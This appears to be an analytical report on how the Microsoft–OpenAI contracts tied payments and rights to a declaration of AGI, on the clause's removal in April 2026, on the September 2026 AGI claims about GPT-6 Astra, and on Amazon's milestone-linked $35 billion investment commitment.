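Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft supported the restructuring and received about 27% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI kept the right to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. The table shows how long the main terms were to last, as OpenAI described them.

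| Term | When it ends |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and exclusive sale of OpenAI's API through Azure, Microsoft's cloud | AGI |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | When the panel verifies AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verifies AGI, or after 2030 if that comes first |
| Compute thresholds on AGI that Microsoft develops with OpenAI's technology | When OpenAI declares AGI |
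| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | After 2032, with or without AGI |
| Microsoft's shareholding, and OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of Azure services | No link to AGI announced |

An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. Altman described the exclusivity more narrowly in BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella. A Halloween Special*, a podcast recorded that week. He said "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory between requests, would stay exclusively on Azure through 2030, and OpenAI would distribute everything else elsewhere. Nadella said the revenue share would last until AGI or "till the end of the term". Both arrangements therefore seem to have had an end date that was not in the announcement.

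Microsoft's most important gain was the right to use models built after AGI. It would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, although post-AGI models would come with "appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not explain who would decide which guardrails were appropriate. If OpenAI could decide alone, it might still be able to restrict what Microsoft did with OpenAI's best systems.

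The research term contained another possible gap. Microsoft's rights to research property, which included models meant only for research or internal use, would end on verification. If OpenAI had built a system that met the definition and used it only to develop further AI, without ever selling it, Microsoft might have had no claim to the most valuable system OpenAI had ever made. Nolan reads the terms as denying Microsoft the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of research models from the start. The announced wording fits better with Microsoft having access to them until the panel verified AGI or 2030 ended.

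The new agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI, which the earlier contract had reportedly barred until 2030. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, its models would be subject to compute thresholds "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models. This probably means that Microsoft could not train such a model with more than a stated amount of computing power. The companies published no number, so outsiders cannot tell how soon the limit would have mattered. A number would be easier to check than a team's intentions, but someone would still have to decide whether the team had used OpenAI's technology, which is difficult when engineers have studied a partner's methods for years.

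The terms in the announcement ended at different points. The compute thresholds applied until AGI was "declared", the revenue share lasted until the panel "verifies" it, and the exclusivity lasted simply "until" AGI. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* described the exclusivity as lasting until the panel had verified AGI, which is probably what the companies meant. Under the published wording, a declaration would have freed Microsoft from the compute thresholds while the panel deliberated, and possibly for good even if the panel rejected it.

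In return for its consent and its new rights, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala told Nolan that the loss of cloud exclusivity was a major concession, but that Microsoft had been struggling to meet OpenAI's demand anyway. Nadella's remarks on BG2 support the second point. He said Microsoft had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. OpenAI also became free to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, if they met "requisite capability criteria". The companies did not publish those criteria either.

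### The price of an earlier answer

The revenue share gave both companies a direct interest in when the panel reached its verdict. For example, if the rate were 20%, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $2 billion on $10 billion of revenue. If the panel verified AGI before OpenAI earned that revenue, OpenAI would keep the $2 billion. BG2's host, the investor Brad Gerstner, assumed a rate of 15%, which would make Microsoft's share $1.5 billion.

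A slow procedure would have been expensive for OpenAI. With annual revenue of $20 billion, the figure in Gerstner's example, a 20% share comes to $4 billion a year, or about $333 million a month. A panel that took six months would cost OpenAI $2 billion, unless the contract backdated the verdict to the declaration. That sum would grow with OpenAI's revenue, so both companies would have had strong views about the panel's timetable as well as its verdict.

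Microsoft's shareholding reduced the conflict a little. If OpenAI kept an extra $2 billion, Microsoft's 27% share of that would be $540 million, leaving it about $1.46 billion worse off before tax instead of $2 billion. The companies also agreed to spread the revenue share payments over a longer period. They did not say whether verification would cancel amounts that OpenAI already owed but had not yet paid. If it did, deferring payments would have made early verification even more valuable to OpenAI.

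These are large sums, but the stakes were smaller and easier to calculate than under the old clause. The stakes would also have shrunk as the fixed dates approached. By 2031, Microsoft's research rights would have expired anyway, and verification would have affected little beyond any remaining exclusivity and revenue share.

### What the announcement left out

Reporters noticed at once how little the companies had disclosed about the panel. Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, found that they had named neither its members nor the way of choosing them. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* asked how the members would reach a decision. The full contract may have answered such questions, but the announcement covered none of the following points:

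- Who appoints the panel. If each company picked one expert and those two picked a third, the third would usually decide the outcome.
- How many members it has. A panel of three could hardly include a specialist in every kind of economically valuable work.
- How it votes. If the decision had to be unanimous, a single member could keep Microsoft's payments flowing.
- What evidence it sees. Members might test the system themselves, or they might have only the results that OpenAI chose to send them.
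- When it must decide. Gerstner described a "relatively quick decision", but the companies gave no deadline.
- Whether anyone can appeal, and if so to whom.

Gerstner told Altman and Nadella that they would "basically select a jury", and neither corrected him. This is weak evidence that the companies would choose the panel's members jointly, because both men were answering a different question, whether they expected to need the panel. Altman replied that it was good to have a process, and that the companies would remain good partners and "figure out what makes sense". He may have expected to settle the matter by negotiation, in which case the panel's rules mattered mainly if talks failed.

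The word "verify" is also ambiguous. The panel might have had to decide for itself whether the system was AGI, or only to check that OpenAI had reasonable grounds for declaring it. The difference could decide a borderline case. In the hypothetical economy described earlier, where an AI system does all the desk work and none of the hands-on work, experts who counted jobs would reject the declaration if they had to decide for themselves, but might approve it if they only had to judge whether counting wages was a reasonable alternative.

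The announcement did not define AGI, so journalists supplied their own definitions. Nolan recalled that OpenAI had publicly described it as a system able to perform most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. The word "cognitive" excludes manual work, so the system in the invented economy would easily meet this definition. CRN Asia wrote of AI "as good as human intelligence". TechRadar called AGI a "formal, technical milestone" under the deal and described a system that learns independently and reasons across domains, but nothing in the announcement supports that description. Nadella told analysts the day after the announcement that he did not expect AGI "as defined, at least by us in our contract" to arrive soon, so the contract evidently contained a definition. It is not publicly known whether that definition still used the 2019 wording.

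The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticized the companies for turning a scientific milestone into "a bargaining chip in a contract". Objecting to that alone would be unfair, since two companies may agree on any test they like for their own payments. The criticism is stronger because a verdict would also have influenced the public. Most people would have heard that independent experts had confirmed the arrival of AGI, without knowing which definition the experts had used or who had chosen them.

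Under the announced terms, only OpenAI could start the process. Microsoft, regulators and the experts themselves had no way to put the question to the panel. The panel protected Microsoft from a premature declaration, but it couldn't stop OpenAI from delaying one, which OpenAI might have wanted to do for fear of public alarm or stricter regulation.

### A panel with public rules

Financial markets have had comparable panels since 2009. In a credit default swap, the buyer pays regular premiums and the seller pays out if a borrower defaults, much like insurance. Thousands of these contracts can depend on the same borrower, and it would be chaotic if each pair of traders went to court over whether it had defaulted. The industry's trade association, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), therefore created regional Determinations Committees, which decide the question once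 for the whole market.

Under ISDA's published rules, a full committee has 15 voting members, ten from the banks that deal in these contracts and five from investment firms. A decision that a default or similar event has occurred needs 80% of the vote, or 12 of 15 members. The ten dealers therefore need at least two investors to reach a decision, and any four members can block it. If the committee falls short of 80%, the question goes to three outside reviewers. If one answer has won at least 60% of the committee's votes, the reviewers can overturn it only if all three agree. The committees publish their decisions and each member's vote.

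Critics have long objected that the member firms trade the contracts they rule on. A bank that has sold protection against a borrower's default loses money if it votes that the default has happened. Defenders answer that dealers usually hold roughly offsetting positions, that the supermajority makes it hard for one group to control the result, and that anyone can inspect the votes. These safeguards help but do not remove the conflict, because the public can see a firm's vote but not its position. In a review commissioned by ISDA and published in 2024, the law firm Linklaters recommended bringing in independent members.

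The AGI panel would have had an advantage here because the companies promised independence from the outset, but independence would have been hard to achieve. Few people who understand advanced AI systems well enough to judge them are free of ties to OpenAI, Microsoft or their rivals, whether through jobs, shares, research funding or close colleagues. A competitor's scientist would be as conflicted as a shareholder, because ending Microsoft's exclusivity could benefit the competitor. The companies could have reduced this problem by requiring members to disclose their interests, but they announced no such rule.

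The main advantage of ISDA's committees is that their members are appointed before anyone knows which borrower will default next. The AGI panel apparently had no members when the companies announced it. If the companies had waited until OpenAI declared AGI to choose the experts, each would have known which system was in question and, from years of public argument, roughly how each candidate would vote. A standing panel would also have had time to agree on its tests. It could have practised on systems that nobody considered AGI, when its disagreements would have had no consequences.

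Part of ISDA's method would not have carried over to an AGI panel. Default is not always obvious. In 2012 the committee for Europe ruled that Greece's debt restructuring had not yet triggered the swaps, then eight days later ruled unanimously that it had. But the committee was applying detailed definitions to a specific event, the use of clauses that forced unwilling bondholders to accept the exchange. Publishing votes and requiring a supermajority would reveal disagreement among an AGI panel's members, and perhaps the reasons for it, but would not give them a way to count economically valuable work.

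### A panel that never sat

The companies never announced any panel members, and there is no public sign that they appointed any. OpenAI never made the formal declaration of AGI that the panel was meant to verify.

Altman came close to declaring AGI in a profile that Forbes published in February 2026, saying that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, as *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* recounts, he explained that he had meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. Nadella responded that he did not think they were "anywhere close to AGI", as quoted in *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella Debate AGI Progress and OpenAI Microsoft Relationship*.

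A remark to a journalist was not a declaration under the contract, and Altman's correction ensured that nobody could treat it as one. The correction would also have made it awkward for OpenAI to declare AGI soon afterwards, since Microsoft could have asked the panel whether the medium-sized breakthroughs had happened since. The exchange shows that the two chief executives disagreed widely, at least in public, after the new procedure had taken effect.

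Later that month OpenAI announced new funding and new partners. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the announcements did not change the terms published in October, so the panel remained part of the agreement. Two months later the companies removed the AGI trigger from their contract, so the panel no longer had anything to verify.

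## The end of the clause and the AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI's new partners in February 2026 included Amazon, whose cloud business competes with Microsoft's, so customers could reasonably wonder which exclusive rights Microsoft still had. In a joint statement on 27 February, OpenAI and Microsoft said that Microsoft kept its exclusive licence. Stateless API requests to OpenAI's models from products it built with Amazon would still run on Azure, and Microsoft would still receive its share of the revenue OpenAI earned through other clouds. In a separate paragraph on AGI, the companies confirmed that neither the contractual definition nor the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had changed.

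That position lasted 59 days, until the companies announced an amended agreement on 27 April. It was at least their third revision since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI, and continuing through 2032 | Non-exclusive through 2032 |
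| Where OpenAI can sell its API | Azure only, until AGI | Any cloud, though products normally ship first on Azure |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that is sooner | Not mentioned |

The announcement doesn't contain the term AGI. OpenAI (2026) wrote only that its payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, inferred from that phrase that the clause had ended. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that the contract no longer had an AGI trigger. If he was right, the research rights presumably run to a fixed date, but the companies haven't announced one.

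### A date and a cap

Applying the new terms does not require a panel, because an accountant can add up what OpenAI has paid. The payments stop when the total reaches the cap or when 2030 ends. The cap preserves a little of the old idea, since payments will end sooner if OpenAI's technology sells very well, but reaching the cap depends on sales rather than intelligence.

The companies did not publish the cap, so outsiders cannot tell which one gained more from the exchange. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI earns $40 billion a year from 2027 to 2030 and owes Microsoft 20% of it, or $32 billion in total. Under the October terms, a verdict of AGI at the end of 2026 would have saved OpenAI all $32 billion. A cap of $24 billion would save it only $8 billion, but with certainty. In this example, OpenAI should prefer the cap unless it thinks the chance of that verdict is above one in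 four. A verdict at the end of 2028 would have saved half as much, so the threshold would be one in two.

Microsoft gave up its exclusivity immediately, although it might have kept it for years if AGI was as remote as Nadella thought. In return, OpenAI could no longer cut off Microsoft's income from OpenAI before 2030 by declaring AGI. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share.

The companies said they wanted flexibility and certainty. Flexibility mattered most to OpenAI, which already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds, as Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Under the February statement, Amazon could not host OpenAI's stateless APIs, which many business customers would have wanted on the cloud where they already kept their data. By September OpenAI was offering GPT-6 Astra through Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, as well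 as through Azure. Under the old terms, OpenAI would have gained the same freedom when AGI arrived, but only after an argument about whether it had.

OpenAI's planned share sale is another likely reason, though the companies did not mention it. According to Tech Trenches, a software newsletter, OpenAI raised money in March at a valuation of $852 billion and confirmed in June that it had filed confidentially for a public offering. Investors want to know what a company will owe its largest partner. Under the October terms, that depended on when OpenAI declared AGI and how experts nobody had yet named would vote. The filing became known only after the amendment, so it is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

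### What Brockman and Huang claimed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 129 days after the amendment. Brockman briefed reporters that day, and his remarks about AGI varied in strength. He suggested that people might look back in a few years and date the creation of AGI to "about this model", and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) reports that he also said AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the single moment he had once predicted. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) quotes his most direct remark, "For me personally, I do think we're there".

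Some press summaries were stronger than the words they quoted. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that Brockman had told journalists the model qualified as AGI, but also quoted him letting readers decide. Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI itself thought Astra probably marked the onset of AGI. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's most intelligent but never calls it AGI.

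Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the launch. He said "we're into the AGI era now", but also that the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra, or the next one. The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, cites this interview for his remark that "we're there", but he made it at the press briefing.

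A reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. According to The New Stack's account, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". This answer was evasive, and certainly not a declaration. Neither his reported remarks nor the launch page mentions any decision by OpenAI's board, which would have had to make the determination under the original contract. The evidence therefore suggests that a senior executive was giving his personal opinion and that the company took no formal action.

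Shortly before the briefing, Altman told an interviewer that a declaration of AGI would have no significance and called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. He nevertheless thought that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close.

On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", credited Astra, and promised 400,000 more of the chips that Nvidia sells for training AI (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). His post also mentioned the 100,000 chips on which OpenAI had trained the model (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). Huang had already announced AGI once that year, when he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to the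 September post within hours, saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

### The case the panel would have heard

If the October terms had still been in force, OpenAI could have formally declared AGI after the briefing, and the panel would have had to rule on the declaration. The companies never published the definition in force by then, so this report has to use the 2019 wording instead, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

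The panel would first have had to decide which version of Astra to judge. The version OpenAI sells refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, so experts would have found it useless for part of a well-paid profession. Without its safeguards, the same model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of that skill, and experts would have found it outstanding at that work.

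On 8 September OpenAI revealed that an unreleased internal model more capable than Astra had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that it had used Astra to formalise and verify the proof. The AGI Society points out that Astra cannot necessarily do alone what several systems can do together. The contract's wording supports this, since it requires a single system. OpenAI could have nominated the internal model instead, but then it would have had to show the experts a system that nobody outside the company had used.

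OpenAI's case on autonomy was fairly strong. Astra operates ordinary software through the screen, as a person does, and scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. It fills routine gaps in its instructions but waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. Microsoft's lawyers could have called this waiting a limit on its autonomy, and OpenAI's could have replied that sensible employees also check with their managers before making such decisions.

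"Outperforms humans" would have been harder to establish. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark includes a direct comparison with people, but on games that nobody is normally paid to play. Its organiser tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions that successful players needed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, provided that the software preserved its reasoning between requests. It did much worse on cost. The human players received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost almost $19,000. To match the human price per game, the run would have had to include about 1,470 games, and the benchmark's public set has only 25.

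OpenAI's launch page gives no human scores for the tests closest to paid work. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, up from 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, the test of complex professional tasks, up from 53.6%. Even a score as low as 41.4% would beat office workers if they scored 35% under the same conditions, though it would be far behind if they scored 90%.

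OpenAI had a test designed for this purpose. GDPval, which it published in September 2025, covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, and both TechRepublic and Tech Trenches noted that OpenAI had left it out of the launch. A high score would not have settled the question, because GDPval consists of one-off assignments and most jobs involve months of connected work. OpenAI may also have had an innocent reason for leaving it out, such as recent models all scoring too close to the maximum for the test to show progress. Still, the panel would probably have asked for this result first.

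Even a system that excelled at office work might not have qualified as AGI. In the invented economy described earlier, a system that works only through a computer could not qualify if the experts counted jobs. If they counted wages, it would have to outperform people at more than $2.8 million of the $3.2 million in desk work, or more than 87.5%. If they took "work" to mean only cognitive work, as in some descriptions of OpenAI's definition, it would have to outperform people at slightly over half of the desk work.

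Two experts who agreed on all of Astra's results could therefore have voted differently. If the panel had to decide for itself whether OpenAI had reached AGI, it would probably have refused to verify the claim on the published evidence, because OpenAI had not shown that Astra outperformed people across most office work, let alone most work. If the panel only had to decide whether OpenAI had reasonable grounds for its declaration, the result would have been much harder to predict.

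### Scoring schemes

The panel could have consulted the research literature. In its comparison of 10 September, the AGI Society set Astra's results against tests proposed over the years, starting with Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation. The Society acknowledged that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. For the imitation game, it had evidence only from earlier GPT models.

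The Employment Test of the computer scientist Nils Nilsson is the closest of these proposals to the contract. It measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. But doing a job acceptably is easier than outperforming the people who do it, and the test doesn't specify what share of jobs would count as AGI. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI would have clarified more. It grades how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers, and it compares systems with skilled adults, so a panel that used it would at least have known which humans to test Astra against.

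*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI systems on ten domains, each weighted at 10%. A model that matched a well-educated adult in nine domains but couldn't store anything in long-term memory would score 90%. Whether Astra earns those last ten points could depend on what counts as memory. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes through a long session and search the earlier parts of it. Brockman told Stratechery that it was a detail whether a system stored its memories in its weights or on a scratchpad, as long as it could learn and adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, warned that such aids can disguise a missing ability.

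The disagreement about memory also affects ARC-AGI-3, since Astra got the lower of its two scores when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark under that condition. It does not treat even a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world does not. It also defines AGI differently from the contract, as the ability to learn any skill a person can as efficiently as a person can. A system that learns quickly but has no professional knowledge might therefore meet ARC Prize's definition without meeting the contract's.

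Many critics of the September claims used stricter tests than the contract's. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. That is a good objection to the claim that Astra matches people at everything, but it would have mattered little to the panel, because a system can fail at many tasks a child can do and still outperform people at most paid work. Marcus had helped to develop the Hendrycks scheme, yet he judged Huang's claim by ten tasks from a bet he had made. Forrester complained that several of those tasks were closer to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, than to AGI.

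### The limits of the timing

One explanation for the September claims is that payments between OpenAI and Microsoft no longer depended on them. Brockman brought up the missing trigger when the reporter asked about a formal declaration. The contrast with February supports this explanation. Altman made a similar claim then, while the trigger was still in force, but within days he had reduced it to a "spiritual" statement. Brockman also used the word "spiritual" in September, but he let his claim stand.

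However, the clause had also given OpenAI a reason to make such claims. Under the October terms, a verified declaration would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, so the April amendment removed the company's largest contractual reason for saying that it had reached AGI. If the amendment still made OpenAI's executives more willing to claim AGI, the risks of doing so must have mattered more to them than the reward. This is plausible, because a casual remark might have started a dispute with Microsoft, and losing before the panel after a formal declaration would have embarrassed OpenAI in front of its investors.

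Huang's claims are a useful comparison because he had no stake in the clause. In March, before the amendment, he said "I think we've achieved AGI" on a podcast and then seemed to retreat slightly, according to Field's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’*. He said much the same in September. His interest in selling chips is enough to explain both statements. OpenAI had its own commercial reasons to claim AGI that the amendment did not affect, and Walsh argued that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

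The other explanation is that Astra really was a large advance. According to Franzen, OpenAI's Aidan Clark told reporters that tests during training had shown a bigger jump in capability from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra than from earlier models to Sol. ARC Prize, which had no product to sell, described a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models could do. On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. The same day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that no lab had solved safety well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). A company that only wanted to promote a product would have little reason to publish such a warning, although a warning can also advertise the product's power.

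The advance was uneven, though. In August, Nvidia scored 100% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 by adding memory and tools to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, which scored only about 30% without them. Much of a high score on that test can therefore come from the software around the model. OpenAI's launch page also includes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. Astra scored 61.2 on it, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9 and below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. If Astra had crossed a general threshold that Sol had not, their scores should have been further apart.

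The two explanations are compatible. Astra's progress in mathematics, cybersecurity and computer use gave Brockman a basis for his claim, and the end of the trigger allowed him to leave it vague without consulting Microsoft. The 129 days between the amendment and the briefing can't show how much each factor contributed, because the events would have come in the same order either way. Tech Trenches, which is harshly critical of OpenAI, concedes this too, calling the dates "a sequence, not a motive". The date of the briefing also depended on when the model was ready, and OpenAI had delayed the release for more safety testing.

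Internal records from before April would be better evidence. They might show whether OpenAI's staff privately called comparable models AGI while the contract still tied large sums to that label, and how much the negotiators knew about Astra when they gave up the trigger. If they had strong early results and still accepted a cap on payments, they probably didn't expect to persuade the panel soon.

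## Amazon's conditional investment in OpenAI and its undisclosed milestone

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that their AGI terms still applied, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. It promised $15 billion by the end of March. It would have to pay the other $35 billion if OpenAI listed its shares in the United States or reached a milestone before the end of 2028. Amazon blacked out the definition of the milestone in the copy of the contract it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The Information had reported two days earlier that the milestone was AGI.

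### How the $35 billion could fall due

Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) is a letter agreement under which Amazon would buy about 50.9 million preferred shares at a fixed price of roughly $688 each. The purchase could happen in three ways.

| Route | Who gives notice | When Amazon buys | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own choice | Amazon, at any time before a listing | On the sixth business day after its notice | Any part of the shares, or all of them |
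| "Mandatory Funding Event" (definition blacked out) | OpenAI, within two business days of the event | Five business days after receiving the notice | All remaining shares |
| Public listing | OpenAI, at least six weeks before the likely listing date | Four weeks after the notice, or five business days after OpenAI publicly files its registration statement, whichever is later | All remaining shares |

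If OpenAI had reached the undisclosed milestone on a Monday, it would have had to tell Amazon by Wednesday, and Amazon's payment would have been due the following Wednesday. Microsoft's expert panel could hardly have met in that time. If OpenAI had given notice late, Amazon's payment deadline would have been extended only by the number of days the notice was late.

Amazon could still have withheld payment if OpenAI's statements about its business were no longer accurate, if regulators had not given any necessary approval, or if OpenAI was insolvent or had agreed to sell itself. Amazon blacked out further conditions, including one about a "Specified Event". GeekWire noted that the $35 billion obligation would also end if a separate collaboration agreement between the companies ended. That agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what would end it.

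The disclosed text does not appoint an expert to decide whether the milestone had occurred, although the undisclosed definition may. If Amazon had rejected OpenAI's notice, OpenAI could have asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to order the purchase. The parties also agreed that a court should not interpret ambiguous terms, which could include the milestone's definition, against the side that drafted them.

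### The evidence that the milestone was AGI

Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. Their sources were three people involved, who had communicated with OpenAI executives. The reporters called AGI "loosely defined" and noted that the companies were still negotiating. Sharma relayed the story for Reuters in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* but could not verify it.

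The signed deal matched much of the story, with the same split between $15 billion and $35 billion and the same listing trigger. The story's sources probably also knew the other condition, at least as it stood on 25 February, but the negotiators had two more days to change it. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) described the alternative to a listing as a "technological milestone", which makes a revenue target less likely, although Bloomberg may have relied on the same sources.

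The two-day deadline for notice would be hard to apply to a loosely defined AGI milestone. The drafters must have expected an event with an identifiable date, such as a benchmark result or a formal decision by OpenAI's board. If the milestone was AGI, the contract probably defined it in more concrete terms.

Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which summarises the deal for investors, refers only to "specified milestones". In its next quarterly report, Amazon (2026) used the same phrase for OpenAI. But the report also covered a $20 billion financing arrangement with OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and there Amazon explained that money would become available as it delivered agreed amounts of computing capacity. Amazon could have described the OpenAI milestone just as briefly without revealing the exact test, but it chose not to.

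The filed letter states that the omitted information is "not material", which is standard wording for redacted contracts. The undisclosed milestone could have obliged Amazon to spend, within days, about a quarter of the $143 billion in cash and marketable securities it held at the end of March. But Amazon had disclosed the sum and the deadline, and its lawyers could have argued that shareholders did not need the definition as well. The notice is therefore weak evidence of what the milestone was, and Amazon's public filings neither confirm nor refute The Information's report.

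### Altman's denial

Altman and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, appeared together on television on the morning of the announcement. According to the transcript published by CNBC (2026), the interviewer, Andrew Ross Sorkin, asked what the conditions on the $35 billion meant. Jassy replied that the money would come "when certain milestones are met" and moved on to the benefits of the partnership. When Sorkin asked Altman whether other investors had similar conditions, Altman talked about the advantages of going public.

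At the end, Sorkin raised the AGI clause in the Microsoft contract and asked whether the new funding round had anything like it. Altman answered with remarks about the pace of progress. Sorkin asked again, this time about "AGI term limits". Altman said the Microsoft deal had such a limit, but that OpenAI now regarded AGI as near and was "not doing new deals that, like, you know, stop when AGI gets reached".

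Altman's statement could be true whether or not the milestone was AGI, although GeekWire took it as a signal that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. If Amazon had to invest once OpenAI reached AGI, the deal would not stop at AGI, and reaching it would trigger the largest payment.

The reason Altman gave is also compatible with The Information's report. A company that expects AGI soon should avoid contracts that end when AGI arrives, because it would lose them early, but it should welcome one that pays it $35 billion at that point. Altman was not necessarily being evasive, since he was answering Sorkin's question about term limits. A flat "no" to the earlier, broader question would have been much stronger evidence against the report, but the confidentiality that led Amazon to redact the definition may have prevented him from giving one.

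### Why Amazon paid

Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, which cites Amazon's quarterly filing of 31 July, Amazon paid $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second, and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. Amazon did not explain why it had made the last payment.

The listing trigger can't have been the reason, because under the letter a listing could not oblige Amazon to pay until OpenAI had filed publicly. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced its confidential filing in June, it had not decided on a date and warned that a listing might "be a while". By late July, OpenAI expected to begin the process of going public in 2027.

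The Financial Times reported on 31 July that Amazon had chosen to pay early. 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026) summarises the report on a Chinese financial site that labels the text as AI-generated. According to this summary, OpenAI had neither gone public nor made the required "major AI technology breakthrough", and Amazon now owned about 5% of the company. Darth Sahara's *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд* (2026), a Russian news item, also reports that the remaining $35 billion arrived ahead of schedule.

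The instalments support this account. Either mandatory trigger would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, whereas it could voluntarily buy only some of them. The $13.7 billion payment therefore looks voluntary. The pattern is not conclusive, because the letter makes one exception, for cases where the law allowed Amazon to buy only some of the shares at first. The amounts alone also don't rule out that OpenAI reached the milestone in July, after Amazon had already bought some shares voluntarily, but the Financial Times' account does, if the summary is accurate.

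Amazon's decision to pay in July is a little surprising, because it had the right to buy at a fixed price until the end of 2028 or a listing. It could have waited to see whether the shares fell in value and still bought later without paying more per share.

Amazon's reasons for investing without waiting for its milestone were most likely commercial. According to 金融界, the Financial Times' sources said that Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI and Microsoft had renegotiated their contract in April. Microsoft had reportedly considered legal action over whether OpenAI's deal with Amazon broke that contract, and the new terms allowed Amazon to sell OpenAI's models freely. OpenAI had also promised to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over eight years, so Amazon's investment could help OpenAI pay Amazon's bills. The renegotiation, which also removed the AGI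 trigger from Microsoft's contract, seems to have persuaded Amazon not to wait.

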